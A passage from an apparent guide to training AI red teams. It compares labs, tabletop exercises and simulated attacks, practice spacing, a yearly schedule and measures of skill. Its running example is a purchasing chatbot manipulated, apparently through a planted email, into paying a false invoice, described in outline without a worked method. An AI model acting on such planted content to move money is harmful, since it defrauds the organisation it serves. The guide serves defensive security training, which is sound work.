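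The disagreement is about whether people can supervise an attack they couldn't carry out. A trial could help settle this. Half of the new testers would learn to attack by hand before directing agents, and the other half would spend the same number of hours only directing agents. Both groups would then check the same agent's reports and look for risks it had missed. If they did equally well, both then and several months later, it would be hard to justify much manual practice.

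Until somebody runs that trial, it makes sense to drop the repetitive parts of practice and keep those that teach judgement. A tester can leave the rewording to an agent, but should still sometimes find a vulnerability, trace its cause and confirm it on her own. New testers probably need more of this practice than experienced ones, because an expert who relies on AI can relearn forgotten skills, but a beginner may never have learned them.

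## Which format should a team use, and how often?

A red team with limited time should spend most of it on short, regular challenge labs, use tabletop exercises to plan what to attack, and run a simulated attack once or twice a year. Nobody has tested this mix, or any fixed interval, on AI red-teamers. Research on other skills supports training people until they reach a set standard, then having them practise the same skill again after a gap. The common advice to practise monthly or quarterly comes mainly from companies, and much of it is about how often to test systems rather than train people.

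### Matching the format to the skill

In this table, (E) marks entries based on evidence, such as the record of a real exercise, and (R) marks entries based on reasoning.

| Skill | Format | Preparation | Feedback | Realism | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing techniques | Challenge lab on a current model (R) | An hour to choose a ready-made lab, days to build one (R) | Immediate, but often only pass or fail (E) | Real model, set target (E) | Attacks that fail on newer models (E) |
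| Using tools | Challenge lab with scripts and agents (R) | About a day (R) | Immediate, with a log of every attempt (R) | Close to daily work (R) | A tool can succeed without the tester knowing why (E) |
| Modelling threats | Tabletop exercise (R) | Minutes for a card game, months for a large event (E) | Discussion and a debrief (E) | Real design, invented results (R) | Whether the attack works (E) |
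| Judging results | Lab with true and false findings to check (R) | One or two days (R) | Exact, because the organiser knows the answers (R) | Real logs, but more errors than usual (R) | Errors nobody thought to plant (R) |
| Reporting | Contest in which a panel judges written reports (E) | Experts to read every report (E) | Detailed comments (E) | Real model and documentation (E) | Whether a busy engineer will act on the report (R) |
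| Working as a team | Simulated attack (R) | Up to 30 person-months for elaborate attacks (E) | Defenders' logs and a joint debrief (E) | High, because defenders respond (E) | Each person may practise only one role (R) |

Most of the entries marked (E) describe how an exercise works. Except for the contest in written reports, they don't show that anyone became better at the skill.

Preparation varies most for tabletops. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (2024) reports that they often cost more than $50,000, and cites CISA guidance that suggests at least three months of planning. PentesterLab's *Tabletop Exercises For Appsec Teams* (2025) says security teams can start today with no budget, in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. The difference is probably due to scale, since an event for several organisations needs far more coordination than a discussion among six colleagues.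 The cheaper kind meets most of a red team's needs from a tabletop.

A handbook for exercise planners from CISA (2023) describes tabletops as informal and stress-free, which suits a comparison of attack paths.

A team can also choose a format by looking at what went wrong in its last real test. Suppose a purchasing chatbot would pay a false invoice from an existing supplier. If nobody on the team thought of trying existing suppliers, the team needs a tabletop. If someone did but couldn't get the attack to work, it needs a lab. If the attack worked but the team spent two days persuading the defenders that the payment was real, a simulated attack would help more.

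### Training to a standard

Most exercises end after a fixed time, regardless of what the players can do by then. In competency-based training, people keep practising until they reach a set standard. Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, combined the results of healthcare studies of this approach. It had a large advantage over other simulation training on tests of skill, but only small benefits for people's behaviour at work and for patients. Few studies measured these last two outcomes.

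*A systematic review and meta-analysis* covers 12 randomised trials of a similar method, in which trainees must show proficiency before they progress. The trials had 239 participants in total, about 20 per trial. Trainees who used the method made 60% fewer errors than those who had other training, completed 47% more steps and took 15% less time.

Part of the advantage may come from extra practice, because people who have to reach a standard keep practising until they do. Medical procedures also have agreed steps, which makes errors easy to count. A red team could more easily set a similar standard for tracing and reporting an attack than for inventing an attack.

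A tester might have to get an unfamiliar version of the purchasing chatbot to make a false payment, repeat this in at least three of ten attempts, find the email responsible in the logs, and write a report that lets an engineer reproduce the attack without asking questions. A tester who does all this within 40 minutes can move on to a harder task, while anyone else should get feedback and try a similar task at the next lab. If red teaming is like medicine, even a big improvement in the lab may lead to only a few more findings in real tests.

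Vermylen and colleagues found no design feature, such as the type of simulator or the source of feedback, that significantly affected how well people learned. This gives a team some reason, though a weak one, to decide what its members should be able to do before spending much of its budget on an impressive cyber range.

### Combining formats

*An exploratory study of mode efficacy in cybersecurity training* (Workman, 2021) compared four versions of a university course. The 209 computer science students were randomly assigned to a version, and all had the same instructor and textbook. At the end of the course, they analysed attacks based on real incidents, then searched a web application for ten major vulnerabilities and fixed them.

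| Version of the course | Students | Average score out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures and laboratory work | 46 | 233 |
| The same, with simulations | 53 | 301 |
| The same, with live activities | 61 | 256 |
| The same, with simulations and then live activities | 49 | 389 |

The simulations were guided exercises in which students identified flawed code, chose a fix, and played both attacker and defender. The live activities were a hackathon and an online CTF. Both were closer to challenge labs than to a simulated attack on a company, so the study provides no evidence for cyber ranges or tabletop exercises.

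Simulations alone improved scores significantly, but live activities alone did not. This may be because students got more from the competitions once they had practised the basics with guidance. If so, a red team should teach a new technique and let people try it in a guided lab before putting them in a contest.

The study is too weak to settle the matter. The group with both kinds of activity also had the most practical work, so the amount of practice may have mattered more than the mix. Workman compared that group's final score only with the score for lectures and laboratory work, and didn't test whether it was significantly higher than the score for simulations alone. The study also didn't include a delayed test.

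More basically, at least some of the figures must be wrong. The printed standard deviations are all below one point on a 500-point test. If they were right, the 23-point gap between live activities and ordinary teaching would be clearly significant, yet Workman reports that it wasn't.

### Spacing practice over time

People usually remember more if they spread their study over several sessions than if they do it all at once. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, combined 31 results from 22 reports, covering more than 3,000 students in real classes. Spacing improved later test scores by 0.54 standard deviations on average.

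In the studies Mawson and Kang included, students studied the same material again after a gap of at least a day. They excluded studies that divided a list of words across several sessions without repeating any of them, because that only spreads out the study time. A red team that covers a new technique every fortnight and never returns to the old ones is likewise only spreading out its training time.

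The best gap between learning something and reviewing it depends on how long people need to remember it. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, gave them one review after a gap of up to 105 days, and tested them between a week and almost a year later. For a test after a week, the best gap was about three days. It rose to eight days for a test after five weeks, 12 days for ten weeks, and 27 days for 50 weeks. Cepeda and colleagues therefore say that no single interval suits everyone.

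Reviewing too soon may be worse than reviewing too late. An earlier experiment by the same group tested 150 people after six months. A gap of one month before the review worked best. Shorter gaps were much worse, but longer ones were only slightly worse.

Sandars and Cecilio-Fernandes (2026), in *Speeding Up Clinical Skills Development in Accelerated Undergraduate Medical Education*, conclude from this research that for skills that depend heavily on factual knowledge, the gap between sessions should be 10% to 15% of the time someone must go without practice. For a tester whose next real test is six months away, that is about three or four weeks. The rule is only a rough guide, since their own example, a second session three weeks into a three-month wait, is closer to 25%.

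These experiments apply more to remembering where a log records the chatbot's actions than to thinking of a new attack. Trials of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training come closer to comparing training schedules, although CPR is mostly a physical skill.

*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018) reports a trial in which 167 nurses practised every one, three, six or twelve months. Each session allowed up to three two-minute attempts. After a year, 58% of the monthly group could perform excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. But the monthly group also practised far more in total, so the trial can't separate the effect of the interval from that of the extra sessions. NOSM, the medical school where the lead author worked, also warned that monthly training could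 mean spending more on equipment and staff time.

Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, avoided the first problem by giving everyone four sessions. They randomly assigned 475 nursing students to daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly practice, and 396 finished. At the start of the fourth session, before any coaching, average scores for chest compressions were 90%, 88%, 83% and 81%. For breaths, they were 88%, 85%, 78% and 68%.

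The daily group had to remember the skill for only a day before that last test, while the quarterly group had to remember it for three months. The results therefore show how quickly beginners can build a skill, but provide little evidence about which schedule makes it last. A new red-teamer could reasonably do several labs in the first two weeks and then join the team's normal schedule.

A smaller trial found no benefit from more frequent practice. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) compared practice at three-month and six-month intervals in 43 medical students. Both groups had a median score of 98%, which left little room for a difference, and the trial was only large enough to detect a large one.

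Reviews of research on CPR training don't agree on an ideal interval between sessions. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR training for children's healthcare staff, reports that monthly refreshers as short as two minutes could help, but that frequent sessions can lead more people to drop out. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies of mixed quality and concluded that total training time seemed to matter less than how trainers structured and reinforced it. A red team might therefore do better with a short lab that everyone attends than with an ambitious monthly exercise that people start to skip.

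### Who recommends monthly or quarterly practice?

PentesterLab, a company that teaches security testing, says of tabletops that "Monthly is ideal, quarterly is minimum," but its article cites no study. Scale AI's *Beyond Code Exploits* recommends monthly adversarial exercises for high-risk AI systems and quarterly ones for others. Scale AI runs such exercises, so it has an interest in frequent testing.

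Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests retesting high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk agents every six months. Amazon Web Services recommends continuous automated scans and scheduled manual exercises, at a frequency that matches each agent's risk.

Scale AI, Microsoft and AWS are mainly concerned with finding weaknesses in systems. How often to retest a system depends on how often it changes and how much harm it could do, whereas a practice schedule for people should depend on what they forget and how much real work they do. A quarterly test might keep an experienced tester in practice, but not a colleague who spends that week on administration.

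The nurses' trial is the closest evidence for monthly practice, but the nurses repeated a two-minute drill rather than discussing a scenario. The trial gives little support for a quarterly minimum, because the three-month group did only slightly better than the six-month group.

A team could also reasonably let some skills lapse and refresh them just before people need them. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a study in which commercial pilots who had lost proficiency regained it with 25 minutes of ground instruction and 90 minutes in the air. A survey of Army aviators suggested that excusing some of them from flying and retraining them later would cost less than keeping everyone in practice.

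A refresher before a test works well for a red team that knows in June that it will test a client's system in October. It works less well for a team that may have to test a new feature tomorrow, or for beginners who have no skill to refresh. Refreshers also don't help people notice new attacks in the meantime. Most teams would probably do best with short, regular labs and an extra refresher before a major test.

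### Events that should prompt practice

A fixed schedule doesn't account for changes in the target, such as a new permission that takes effect the day after a quarterly exercise. Microsoft runs extra tests after major changes, such as a model upgrade or a connection to a new tool, and a training programme can add exercises at the same points.

| Event | What may have gone out of date | What to practise |
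|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the chatbot's model | Wordings and some techniques | Repeat a sample of old attacks, then use the new model in the next lab |
| The chatbot gains permission to change suppliers' bank details | The threat model | Hold a 30-minute tabletop before the permission takes effect |
| Researchers publish a new class of attack | Knowledge of techniques | Teach the method, then try it on a practice target |
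| A tester goes three months without a real test | Memory of the procedure | Complete an unfamiliar task alone before the next real test |

The three-month limit is a judgement based on rates of skill loss in other fields, and a team should change it if its own results suggest a different one. Evidence from aviation supports having a limit. Gawron describes a study of 176 military pilots in which those who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties. Among the proficiency-only pilots, those who had flown that way for two years or more did worse than the rest. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that practice may not fully replace real work.

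Triggers should usually change the subject of the next lab rather than add a session, because a team whose systems change every week would otherwise have no time left to test them. The team could reserve extra sessions for changes that affect money, private records or the system's ability to contact outsiders.

### A year for a team of six

The two programmes below are illustrations. No study has tested either of them, and a team should adjust the hours to its own weaknesses.

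| Activity | Full programme, per person | A quarter of the time, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour labs | 26 labs, 52 hours | 12 labs, 24 hours |
| Half-day tabletops of four hours | 4 tabletops, 16 hours | 1 tabletop, 4 hours |
| Three-day simulated attacks, at eight hours a day | 2 attacks, 48 hours | None |
| Reserve for unexpected changes | Taken from the labs | 1 hour |
| Total per person | 116 hours | 29 hours |
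| Total for six people | 696 hours | 174 hours |

The full programme takes each person about 14 and a half working days a year. The fortnightly lab could begin with half an hour on an unfamiliar task without coaching, which gives the team a fair measure of what people remember. The organiser would then explain a technique for 20 minutes, and the team would practise for 50 minutes and spend the last 20 writing up a finding. Every third lab could repeat a method from one or two months earlier on a different target. The team should also do a few labs without AI help.

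The team could hold the four tabletops in January, April, July and October, and simulated attacks in March and September. In January, it would rank possible attacks on the purchasing chatbot and estimate how likely each is to succeed. In the February labs, it would build and try the most promising attacks. In March, it would use them against defenders in a cyber range. April's tabletop could begin with the January estimates that turned out to be wrong.

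These totals leave out preparation. If a lab takes four hours to prepare, a tabletop 24 and a simulated attack 120, preparation adds 440 hours over the year, almost two thirds of the time the exercises take. Ready-made labs and card games would reduce this, as would reusing the same copy of the chatbot in all three formats.

A team with a quarter of the time should cut the simulated attacks first, because they take 48 of the 116 hours. Sandars and Cecilio-Fernandes recommend that trainers who are short of time keep retrieval practice with testing, in which people recall and perform a skill before they get feedback. Monthly labs can provide this. The single tabletop should come before the year's most important real test, so that the team can use the plan straight away. The team could keep some contact with defenders by inviting a defender to a few of the labs to show what each attack left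 in the logs.

A team whose testers already attack well but struggle to work with defenders could replace four of the 12 labs with a one-day simulated attack, which takes the same eight hours.

### Keeping the material fresh

A programme can run on schedule for years and still teach old attacks. Players who have already solved a task learn much less from solving it again in the same way. In system testing, repeating old attacks can still find new problems, because an attack can start working again after a model update. Akto, an AI security company, goes too far when it says that repeating the same set of attacks every quarter finds nothing new after the first run.

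The team should retire a task once most people have solved it or the answer has spread. It should keep a few old tasks unchanged, along with the old model, to check whether people are forgetting. Before each lab, the task's author should run the known solution several times on the current target. If the solution no longer works, the task may be impossible, and the players could waste two hours before anyone finds out.

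A team should keep some new tasks out of practice so that it can use them as tests. *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 26,258 family doctors and trainees to see some exam questions again or not. Those who saw them again later got 58% of the repeated questions right, compared with 43% in the control group. On rewritten versions of the questions, the gap was only 58% to 52%. Participants answered the rewritten questions about a year later, so forgetting may explain part of the smaller gap. Still, a team that tests people on tasks they have already practised will probably overestimate how well they can do on other tasks.

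If the team writes 40 tasks a year, it could hold back ten for testing. People can't be tested on tasks they wrote, so the writers should work in pairs and set tasks for each other. PentesterLab also recommends rotating scenario writers. After a year of tasks by one writer, players may have learned to guess what that person likes to hide.

Real findings are the best source of new tasks. Suppose a tester discovers that a client's chatbot trusts any invoice that quotes a genuine order number. To turn this into a lab, she would take these steps:

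1. Get permission to reuse the finding, and remove anything that could identify the client.
2. Rebuild the weakness in the practice chatbot with invented suppliers and orders.
3. Define success as an outcome, such as a false payment in the log.
4. Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the finding to try it.
5. Record the model version, the date and the known solution.

The team can use failures in the same way. An attack that failed when everyone expected it to work makes a good forecasting task, and a false finding that nearly reached the client belongs in the set of reports to check. The team can also reuse the same weakness in a different setting, such as a customer-service agent that trusts any message with a genuine booking number. Sandars and Cecilio-Fernandes cite evidence that practising in varied situations reduces skill loss.

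### What to measure

Feedback forms are the easiest way to evaluate an exercise, but they often ask the wrong questions. DomPrep, a publication on emergency preparedness, criticised a sample form from FEMA because its eight statements asked for general opinions and had no direct connection to the exercise's objectives. A red team would learn more from these measures:

- The share of held-back tasks that people solve on their first attempt, before any coaching.
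- The share of reports that an engineer can reproduce without asking for help.
- The number of false findings people accept and genuine findings they reject.
- The gap between people's forecasts and their results, which Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) suggests spaced practice can narrow.
- The share of actions from debriefs that somebody completes and then checks.
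- Serious weaknesses that the team missed in a real test and someone else found later.

A team of six should judge these numbers over a year and read the individual cases. The last measure takes especially long to produce results, and nobody will ever discover some of the weaknesses the team missed. It is still worth tracking because it measures the team's actual work, where the medical research found that training had the smallest effects.

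Teams can easily improve their results on other measures without getting better at red teaming. People can attend every session without concentrating. They can collect flags by looking up answers and raise the number of findings by reporting one weakness in 20 different wordings. PentesterLab suggests tracking whether teams handle scenarios faster, but a team may get faster because the scenarios have become familiar or because it has stopped checking its results.

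Attack success rate is useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot against the same attacks. When it is used to measure testers, those who choose weak targets score higher, and scores fall when the defences improve.
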